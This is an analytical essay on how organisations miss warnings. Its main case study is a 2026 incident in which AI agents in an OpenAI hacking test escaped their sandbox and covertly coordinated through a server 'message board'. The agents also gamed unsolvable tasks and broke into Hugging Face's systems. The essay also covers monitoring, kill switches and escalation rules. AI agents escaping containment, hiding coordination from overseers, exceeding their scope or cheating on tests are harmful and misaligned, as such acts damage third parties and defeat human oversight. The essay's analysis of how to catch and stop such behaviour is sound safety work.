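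It is hard to tell how well the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing another 22 safely without changing anything. NASA also began making technical changes, such as inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit, during the same period, so any improvement can't be credited to the technical authority alone.

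The reform also has an obvious weakness, which is that the holders of technical authority could grow used to a danger as easily as their colleagues. They work with the same people and read the same flight records, and NASA had grown used to foam coming off after it did so on many earlier flights without disaster. In a software company, they would also need requirements to enforce. Microsoft had no agreed rule that a stolen key must not give access to a customer's whole cloud.

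### Protection for people who report mistakes

Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report their own errors. In the United States, a pilot who drifts off the assigned altitude can send a confidential report to NASA, which has run the reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

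NASA's role matters because it does not license pilots and cannot punish them. A company could copy this by having an outside firm collect reports from staff who have clicked on a malicious link or left a server open. But removing names takes time, which an employer under attack may not have, so staff who call the security team directly would also need protection from punishment.

Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, and the reports have alerted authorities to many hazards. But aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from reporting. The number of reports also doesn't show how often a mistake occurs, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may mean only that pilots trust the system more.

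Protection for errors is different from a right to disagree. According to Harrison, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control had a much narrower process for formal dissent than the NRC. Staff could refuse to concur only with management directives, and only over serious operational or legal concerns or substantial flaws in the process.

In Singapore, by contrast, the panel that advised IHiS's board on whom to punish considered both whether each person had followed orders and done their job and whether their action or inaction had contributed to the outcome. Under the second test, two managers who made the same mistake could receive different penalties if hackers attacked only one of them. The three letters of commendation for staff who had pursued the suspicious activity were a better signal to others, but they may not outweigh the two dismissals for someone deciding whether to report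 a mistake.

### What makes managers listen

All these channels work only if a manager takes the warning seriously. The experiments on the deaf effect suggest that this depends partly on who delivers it. Two other pieces of research cover how managers treat subordinates who speak up.

Ethan Burris published three studies in 2012 that compared employees who spoke up to challenge existing practices with employees who spoke up to support them. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers, were less likely to endorse their ideas, and tended to see them as less loyal and more threatening. These findings fit the poor performance reviews that objectors at the NRC described, and suggest that a manager could give such a review in good faith.

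In a field study published in 2014, Nathanael Fast, Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own ability to do the job asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In an experiment, the researchers made some participants feel less competent as managers. Those participants sought less advice, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on what the employee said.

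None of this research involved a warning about an attack or a reactor, so it can't show how much a manager's insecurity matters when the danger is serious. But former NRC officials described a similar problem, saying that objections sometimes stalled because managers lacked the technical knowledge to resolve them. An insecure manager who receives an expert's warning needs a second expert to consult, preferably one who had no part in the original decision. The NRC's panels provide such experts, and a deputy CISO from another product group might also fill this role.

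## Missed and rejected warnings at AI laboratories

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the software inside it. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had several of the arrangements that other organisations adopt after a breach, including staff on call for security alerts, an internal group of safety leaders and a board committee for safety and security. Even so, the company took about eight weeks to understand the problem after its staff saw signs of it.

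The two main accounts came out on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page post-mortem by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups. Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff noticed comes from the company's own account.

### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

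The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI's technical report explains that the July test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both limits. They also left notes for one another on the internal server that supplied them with software, and OpenAI calls this server their "message board".

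| 2026 | What staff noticed | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | "An internal team" | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during ExploitGym and using the server as a message board | On-call response staff | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of the server, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the server offline, then repaired and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
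| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a security incident | OpenAI staff, as Hugging Face's customers | Asked whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Unusual activity involving the server's credentials | Security responders, then executives | Stopped the test and worked out that OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue.

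### The sightings in May and June

The May sighting is the hardest to judge because OpenAI has published too little about it to show which step failed. The team may have kept the observation to itself, told someone who was not responsible for acting on it, or told a manager who did nothing.

AI researchers often see models cheat, and OpenAI describes this as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to correct. Most of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of code. A researcher who saw an agent do something similar may in good faith have treated it as a training defect to fix in the next version, rather than as a security incident. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident. Staff at SingHealth similarly did not count failed break-ins as reportable incidents.

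On 27 June, the on-call staff traced an alert about network scanning to the ExploitGym test. They recognised that the agents were using the server to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

The responders looked into the alert and found agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, which was a fault in the test regardless of what they thought of the scan. The scan may have seemed normal to them because the test involved hacking. An alert that would be alarming from any other program is weak evidence of trouble when the program's task is to attack software, so the responders had much the same problem as Target's analysts.

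This warning failed at the decision stage. People examined it and understood much of it, but let the activity continue. It is unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves, or who received their advice. The server failed late on 4 July. If someone had signed a one-week risk acceptance, it would have recorded that the agents had a message board and that a named person had agreed to leave it alone until that day.

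### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, eight days after the on-call staff identified the message board, the leaders of the outage response did not know it existed. It adds that these leaders did not see the significance of the agents' communications. The warning had reached incident responders but not the leaders responsible for that work, most likely because the on-call staff considered the matter closed. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the staff feared extra work, as the manager at SingHealth did.

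Within two days, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw they had used and reported it to the server software's developer. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, but the same steps would have been a creditable response to an outside attacker. On 7 July, the company started running the same kind of test again. Early the next day, agents were back on the internet, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

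The obvious way to check the repair was to see whether the agents would look for another way out. OpenAI's timeline includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. If agents made them, the attempts were a sign that the repair had not stopped the behaviour.

When OpenAI messaged Hugging Face on 17 July, it was asking as a possible victim, which shows how little of the earlier knowledge had spread. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert, and the next day its staff found that passwords and keys collected by its agents matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. OpenAI deserves some credit for the alert, but it needed information from Hugging Face to understand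 what had happened.

It then stopped the test, told Hugging Face the same day that it had made the connection, and announced its involvement on 21 July. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. As at SingHealth, the organisation reacted quickly once senior people understood the problem, which suggests that the earlier delay happened lower in the organisation.

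Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes more gently that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hindsight is a fair defence for 27 June, when the activity was ambiguous, but a weaker one for 7 July. By then, agents had taken administrator control of a server, and the company was restarting the test before anyone had explained why they did it. A competent outsider who learnt this that day would probably have called it a fault without knowing anything about Hugging Face.

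### Signs in the agents' own records

OpenAI also had written evidence that nobody read in time. Its models produce a chain of thought, a running text in which they reason about a task, and some agents noted there that they might be going too far. One excerpt OpenAI published reads, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Such notes, like alerts from a security tool, are useful only if a person or another program checks them.

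OpenAI had software that checked chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff, and less on research tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim should be treated with caution, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learnt from the incident, so it is not surprising that they can recognise it. Paging someone also gets a warning through only the first step or two. On 27 June, the test continued even though an alert had reached people who investigated it.

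The test results contained a weaker sign. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and the test's creators have said that some of the tasks may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to pass. It would be harsh to call this a missed warning, because a useful test of ability includes tasks that no model can do yet, and it is hard to tell a very difficult task from an impossible one.

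### What METR and Redwood could check

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack. OpenAI says it detected nothing suspicious until 19 July.

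However, the investigation cannot confirm who at OpenAI knew what. Its scope excluded the May events and OpenAI's own investigation process. The advice of 27 June fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but nearly all the records the three investigators examined were from 7 July or later. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that the July leaders had not heard of the message board. The claim is somewhat believable because it embarrasses the company, but it also protects those leaders, much as GMO's statement that nobody had told its chief executive protected him.

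The three investigators disclosed the limits on their independence. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, though they wrote that, apart from the cuts they had marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting decisions. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar reason to be tactful.

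### The emails to executives

The most direct evidence of a rejected warning appeared a month later, in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the July incident, two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

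The employees' concern is documented in messages that the newspaper saw. The executives' answer probably comes from the same exchange, though the wording leaves some doubt. The statement that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to discuss the matter, according to the text that Business Standard (2026) reprinted.

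In its post-mortem, OpenAI concedes that its monitoring had concentrated on other work, which supports the two employees on the main point. Their warning got further than the ones in May and June, reaching executives with the authority to act, but the executives gave it less weight than a release date. In the terms used for the earlier breaches, they discounted the warning, as Microsoft's product team did with Andrew Harris's.

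The executives may have had a better argument than the reply suggests. Testing hacking ability is itself a safety measure, because the company uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and delaying the test delays those results. But the employees were asking for better monitoring, which takes staff time and computing power and need not have held up the tests for long. If the executives wanted to go ahead at once, they could have run the most dangerous test last, or accepted the risk in writing until the monitoring was ready.

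It is harder to say whether listening to the employees would have protected Hugging Face, because that depends on what monitoring they had in mind and whether someone would have acted on its alerts. It is also not public how many other requests the executives turned down that spring without harm following.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same newspaper report, says that employees named the president, Greg Brockman, and the CISO, Dane Stuckey, as the people who make most day-to-day security decisions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was less involved. This division of work is not evidence that either Brockman or Stuckey received or answered the emails.

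OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. This general assurance does not show whether executives gave the two employees a reasonable answer. Nor does the existence of internal channels, because the two had already reached top executives without one.

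OpenAI sometimes puts testing ahead of a launch. 杨 noted that it had suspended the release of another model, GPT-6.1, by the end of September. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Successful warnings get less attention than failures, so the published cases probably overstate how consistently OpenAI ignores warnings. But this warning came after the Hugging Face incident, when ignoring a bad result would have been much more embarrassing.

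### Reports from outside researchers

Independent security researchers told the Times they had recently found flaws through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said other flaws would have let them see the company's internal code and users' conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company acts immediately when it receives such reports.

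These warnings came from outside researchers whom OpenAI had not hired, but they have to pass through the same steps inside the company as internal warnings do. Both accounts could be true if a junior employee or an automated system rejected the reports before the security team saw them, in which case they never reached anyone accountable for them. If the security team did see the reports and thought them unimportant, it misjudged them. Knowing when the researchers wrote, when OpenAI first replied and when each repair was finished would do much to settle the dispute.

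Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, offered a broader explanation. According to 杨, he said OpenAI's security was about what one would expect of a laboratory that had expanded very rapidly over four years and cared more about beating its competitors than about strengthening its own systems. The House committee gave a similar explanation for Equifax's problems. This kind of explanation may be right in both cases, but it doesn't help explain why one particular report received no answer.

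### Complaints about launch dates in 2024

OpenAI's staff had complained about hurried testing before. In a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal, three unnamed people said that some of the company's safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests in the spring of 2024. The tests were meant to prevent the GPT-4 Omni model from causing catastrophic harm. OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the company invited employees to a party to celebrate the product before testing had begun.

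An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. But a second, unnamed representative admitted that OpenAI had squeezed the review into a single week and said the company was rethinking its approach, The Verge reported. This partly confirms the complaint. Sending out invitations to a launch party before testing is finished makes it very awkward for testers to report a serious problem, even if nobody tells them to keep quiet.

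A group of current and former OpenAI employees went public with broader concerns later that year, without giving many details. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, made a single specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that one reason for the lack of detail was that staff had signed agreements forbidding them from saying more. OpenAI said it was removing some of the stricter terms. Such agreements make the public record unreliable, because a vague accusation may or may not conceal a serious warning.

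### Dismissals over alleged leaks

OpenAI has dismissed several safety researchers over their handling of confidential information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on its team for controlling very advanced AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies and had sent it to some of its directors after a security incident. By his account, the personnel department gave him a formal warning for sending it. OpenAI later dismissed him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. He thought the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied this and disputed his description of its security.

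His memo reached the board, so it completed the last step on the path, in which the people at the top learn what remains unfixed. If he is right about the reprimand, he was punished for going over his managers' heads. Colleagues who heard about it would then have had a reason not to do the same, as many staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did after seeing what happened to objectors. But outsiders cannot tell which side's account of the dismissal is correct.

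The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it. It later defended the decision as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

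The three researchers answered in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the news site The Information, which had published an article about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Each of them also answers a separate allegation:

- Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work at the time, and that he tried to follow them.
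- Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says that he kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and that the IT department failed to remove it. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

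If Wang's story is accurate, she gave a small internal warning when she reported an unnecessary way into an executive's mailbox, and the people responsible for closing it did not finish closing it. It would be a poor outcome if OpenAI then held the result against her.

The letter is one side's account, written by people defending their reputations, and OpenAI has not published its findings. A company also has good reason to be strict about secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. The letter's complaint is that former colleagues no longer know what they may say, and to whom. It does not quite claim that OpenAI dismissed the three for raising a safety concern, and nobody has shown this.

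That complaint is persuasive even if OpenAI was right about all three. Staff who know that colleagues lost their jobs for talking to outsiders, but not what those colleagues shared, can only protect themselves by saying less than the rules allow. This affects the second step, deciding whether to report a problem. It could be particularly bad for outside investigators, because METR's access in July depended on employees who were willing to explain things. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who was at fault.

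### David Robinson's resignation

Two days after the Journal's report, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). No reports link his departure to the three dismissals.

Robinson argued that OpenAI worked by trial and error, releasing models and then correcting the problems that appeared. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages and notes that he cited the Hugging Face breach. Robinson described his colleagues as intelligent, hardworking people who try to make good choices. He called for nuclear-level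 safeguards (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI said it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson's argument fits the events of July well. OpenAI found a flaw, repaired it and resumed testing, and a few days later the agents exploited another. But a broken culture is a vague diagnosis, as it was when the review board applied it to Microsoft, and it doesn't identify who should have stopped the test on 27 June. Robinson's objection to a general way of working is also harder to trace than an email about a particular test, because no single person can accept or reject it. Resigning in public gave him a larger audience but left OpenAI with one fewer person inside who might object to the next launch.

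### Incidents at Meta, Anthropic and Google

Laboratories other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. 杨 reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have each disclosed that their most capable systems left a test environment and attacked other computers without the company knowing. If nobody knew, the failure came at the first step, because there was no warning to pass on.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Meta told a model to hack into an invented business inside a test environment, but the model broke into a real business whose website used the same name. Meta said Irregular, a contractor helping to run the tests, had wrongly given the model access to the internet. Anthropic blamed the same mistake by the same contractor for three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies. Irregular said it had resolved the problems and was developing new standards for such tests.

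When two laboratories use the same contractor, a warning at one may be urgent for the other. Capita had this problem between its business units. Meta and Anthropic are competitors, so neither had an obvious reason to tell the other about an embarrassing mistake, and only Irregular was certain to know that both were its customers. These facts do not establish who discovered the mistake first, how soon Irregular told its other customers, or whether anyone had questioned the internet access beforehand.

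Anthropic also lost a senior safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in February 2026 with a public two-page letter. The letter mentioned constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). Sharma was worried about several connected crises, and AI was only one of them. The quoted phrase suggests a conflict between safety and other goals, but it doesn't identify a particular weakness or a manager who refused to fix it, so we can't tell from it at what stage, if any, a warning was ignored.

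More than ten incidents of AI systems acting without authorisation at OpenAI had become public by the end of September, which 杨 reports was the most at any laboratory. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research organisation and has long criticised OpenAI, blamed weak security and careless training, but thought that its competitors were not much better. The count is a poor way to compare laboratories, because one that reviewed fewer of its models' runs would have fewer incidents to disclose. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after July and published some of what it found.

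## How an AI laboratory should handle a safety or security concern

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour had contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The company already had a published policy for raising concerns and an anonymous hotline, and California law required it to keep such a channel. But neither the policy nor the law required anyone to respond quickly to an employee who had seen an agent using the internet without permission.

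### What the laboratories promise their staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, interns and contractors, and treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and deliberate breaches of the company's AI rules. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that one of the company's models or products could cause harm, for instance because of gaps in monitoring. OpenAI sets no deadline for answering these concerns. Compliance staff discuss them with experts and can pass them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (made up of internal safety leaders) or the board's safety committee.

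The compliance team's job is to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information. This could help when a warning hasn't reached those people. It would do less for the two employees who asked OpenAI's executives for better monitoring, because the team could find that the right people had already decided and close the matter.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Objectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) complained most about poor performance reviews, so this exception could weaken the protection considerably.

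OpenAI's staff have clearer rights than they did two years earlier. The company opened its hotline in April 2024, according to the background page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. That July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegally kept staff from speaking out, ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Staff may now go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first.

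Drew writes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's update followed similar steps by Anthropic and could push other companies to do the same. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops more dangerous models, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. A report about the executive in charge of the policy could go to the board. The promise was narrow because an employee can have a serious worry about a model when nobody has broken a rule. Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff. It tells employees to speak up and prohibits retaliation, but Google wrote it for the whole company and not for people worried about a particular model.

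AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says it has evidence that many employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' policies. It also warns that an internal policy usually gives employees no right they can enforce in court. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. People who report internally therefore need legal protection too. The finding doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If nine in ten whistleblowers start inside the company, they would make up about that share of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

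### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed.

A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting that it has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates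 to the person who reported, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an agents' message board may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. Even a safety researcher would have struggled to argue in late May that a few notes on a server pointed to a billion-dollar disaster. The researcher might instead have argued that OpenAI was not following the safety framework that the Act requires it to publish. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and only "in some cases" models used internally. The agents in May were in research training runs, so the framework may not have covered them.

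The Act's timetable is also slow for an emergency. Someone who reported the message board on the first day, 26 May, would have been due one monthly update in the 46 days before the attack on 11 July, when the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months. From August 2026, the directive also protects people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. In the EU, OpenAI therefore also protects former employees, job applicants and suppliers. The law protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or a company has failed to act on an earlier report in time.

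The United States appears to have no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect staff and contractors who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill does not appear to have passed. If it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

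These laws mainly protect the person who reports. None of them requires a laboratory to stop a test while it looks into an employee's concern.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a model

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, and the company's leaders could reject them. The board's safety committee oversaw those decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 and put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. That figure gives some idea of what the two employees had been asking executives to pay for, though they may have wanted less.

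OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies write. OpenAI described full safety cases for AI as an aspiration.

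Several senior people should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run, according to 杨's (2026) summary of OpenAI's guidelines, *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The executives in charge of the run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Such a veto would have spared Andrew Harris at Microsoft much of his trouble if one of the reviewers had agreed with him.

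In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research in an isolated environment, use by OpenAI's staff, and release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it pages the security team and stops the job. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors all internal use of models with tools.

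OpenAI has also built a central switch for research jobs. *Control Room* explains that the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that output also halts if the switch breaks down.

Responders can still be slow to decide to stop a job, even when they have a faster way to stop it. On 20 September, an agent in a training run exploited a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person started looking into it three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reported, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent reaching the internet seems to qualify, so the responders either did not treat it as severe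 or missed the deadline. Under the November rules, this kind of alert triggers an automatic stop, so responders no longer have to make that decision.

Automatic stops only work for behaviour that software can detect. An employee who thinks that a test shouldn't start, or that the monitoring has a gap, still depends on a policy with no deadlines for safety concerns.

### A procedure with owners and deadlines

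The earlier failures suggest how a laboratory could close that gap, although nobody has tested the whole of the procedure below.

An employee first writes down what they saw, what harm could follow, when it will be too late to act, and what they want someone to do. They don't need proof or a solution. The SingHealth manager waited for more information because he expected his bosses to ask for it. A form on which employees may write "I can't explain this" removes that reason to wait. The employee's original words stay attached to the concern, however often other people summarise it.

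One named person then has to accept responsibility for the concern. Until someone does, it belongs to the duty manager who received it, and anyone who says it isn't theirs must find a colleague who agrees to take it. Equifax emailed its warning to more than 400 people without getting any of them to accept responsibility for it. Whoever accepts the concern also needs authority over everything the problem affects, which the heads of Capita's business units lacked.

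The owner has a fixed time to answer, which depends on how urgent the concern is:

| Urgency | Someone accepts it within | The owner answers within | If the answer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm may be happening now | 30 minutes | 4 hours | The job stops and the chief executive gets a call |
| A risky test or release is coming | 1 working day | 3 working days, and before it starts | The test or release waits |
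| Another serious weakness | 1 week | 30 days | The owner's boss has to answer |

The person who raises the concern chooses its row in the table. The owner can move it to a row with a longer deadline by giving a reason, which the person who raised it can challenge. The owner can answer that they will fix the problem by a certain date, that they disagree and why, or that someone has accepted the risk. "We are looking into it" doesn't count as an answer. The system escalates overdue concerns automatically, so nobody has to keep raising one for three years, as Harris did, and a mistaken deadline can't pass unnoticed, as it did at First American.

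Anyone who wants to leave the problem open has to get a signed risk acceptance with a fixed expiry date, which OPM's extension for its lapsed authorisations lacked. The signer should have authority over both the release and the company's security, and should not earn a bonus for releasing on time.

People on call should have stop authority for a few events, meaning that they can halt work on safety grounds without first getting a manager's consent. Suitable triggers would be an agent reaching a network it should not, agents in separate jobs communicating, or someone discovering that the monitoring is off. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and should require a written explanation of what went wrong and approval from someone who does not run the job. OpenAI had no such explanation when it restarted its tests on 7 July. It has since promised a framework of this kind, with clearer rules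 about who approves a restart and triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents.

Finally, the board's safety committee gets a monthly list of every serious concern that is still open, with its age, its owner and the latest answer. Managers can add a reply but cannot edit the author's words. This prevents a report like "I could see another customer's card receipt" from being changed to "on track" as it passes up the management chain, as happened at the ticket company.

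### Giving and receiving a warning

The wording of the emails that the two OpenAI employees sent is not public. Someone with a similar worry might write:

> The hacking test starts on Monday with no monitor checking the agents' reasoning. I have not seen an agent get out of this environment, but if one did, we would probably learn of it from a network alert a day or more later. Please turn the monitor on for this test, or run the test after all the others. I need an answer by noon on Friday.

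The last sentence makes the warning sound weaker, but it will save the author from an awkward correction later. The request is also small, so an executive who would refuse to postpone a whole series of tests might agree to change their order.

Employees should send a warning to one person who can act on it and record it in the official system, rather than post it in a busy chat. If that person made the decision in question, the warning should go to someone else. The category of the report can also matter. For example, an OpenAI employee who believes that someone deliberately broke an AI safety rule can report it as misconduct, a category that comes with a deadline.

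Employees should be careful about keeping their own copies of documents. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so. Its promise about outside reporting covers regulators, legislators and other public bodies, so it does not cover a research group such as METR. Anyone thinking of sharing confidential material with outsiders should first talk to a lawyer, preferably one who does not work for the company.

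The person receiving a warning should start by repeating it in their own words and asking whether they have understood it correctly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires this of managers when an employee refuses to concur with a draft, and it takes a minute. A useful next question is "What would we expect to see if you were right?" because the answer often suggests a quick test. Asking for a solution is less useful, since the person who notices a problem often can't solve it.

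A manager who cannot judge the warning should consult an independent expert. A manager who decides not to act on it should tell the employee and explain why, because a vague promise to think about it leaves the employee unsure whether to raise it with someone more senior.

The manager should also assign people to help, because staff will learn to keep quiet if whoever reports a problem spends the weekend working on it alone. For the following year, a second manager should check the performance reviews of the employee who reported the problem, since the first manager may have sincerely but unfairly come to see that employee as difficult.

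### The late May observation as a hypothetical

OpenAI has published the times when its agents acted on 26 May 2026, but not the time when its staff noticed. At 11.24 am San Francisco time, an agent got the internal software server to pass a request to an outside address. Agents on an unrelated job used login tokens they had found online to write to Hugging Face, and by 1.53 pm they had a working relay there that let them reach other websites. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access.

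Everything in the following timeline is hypothetical, except for the details in brackets.

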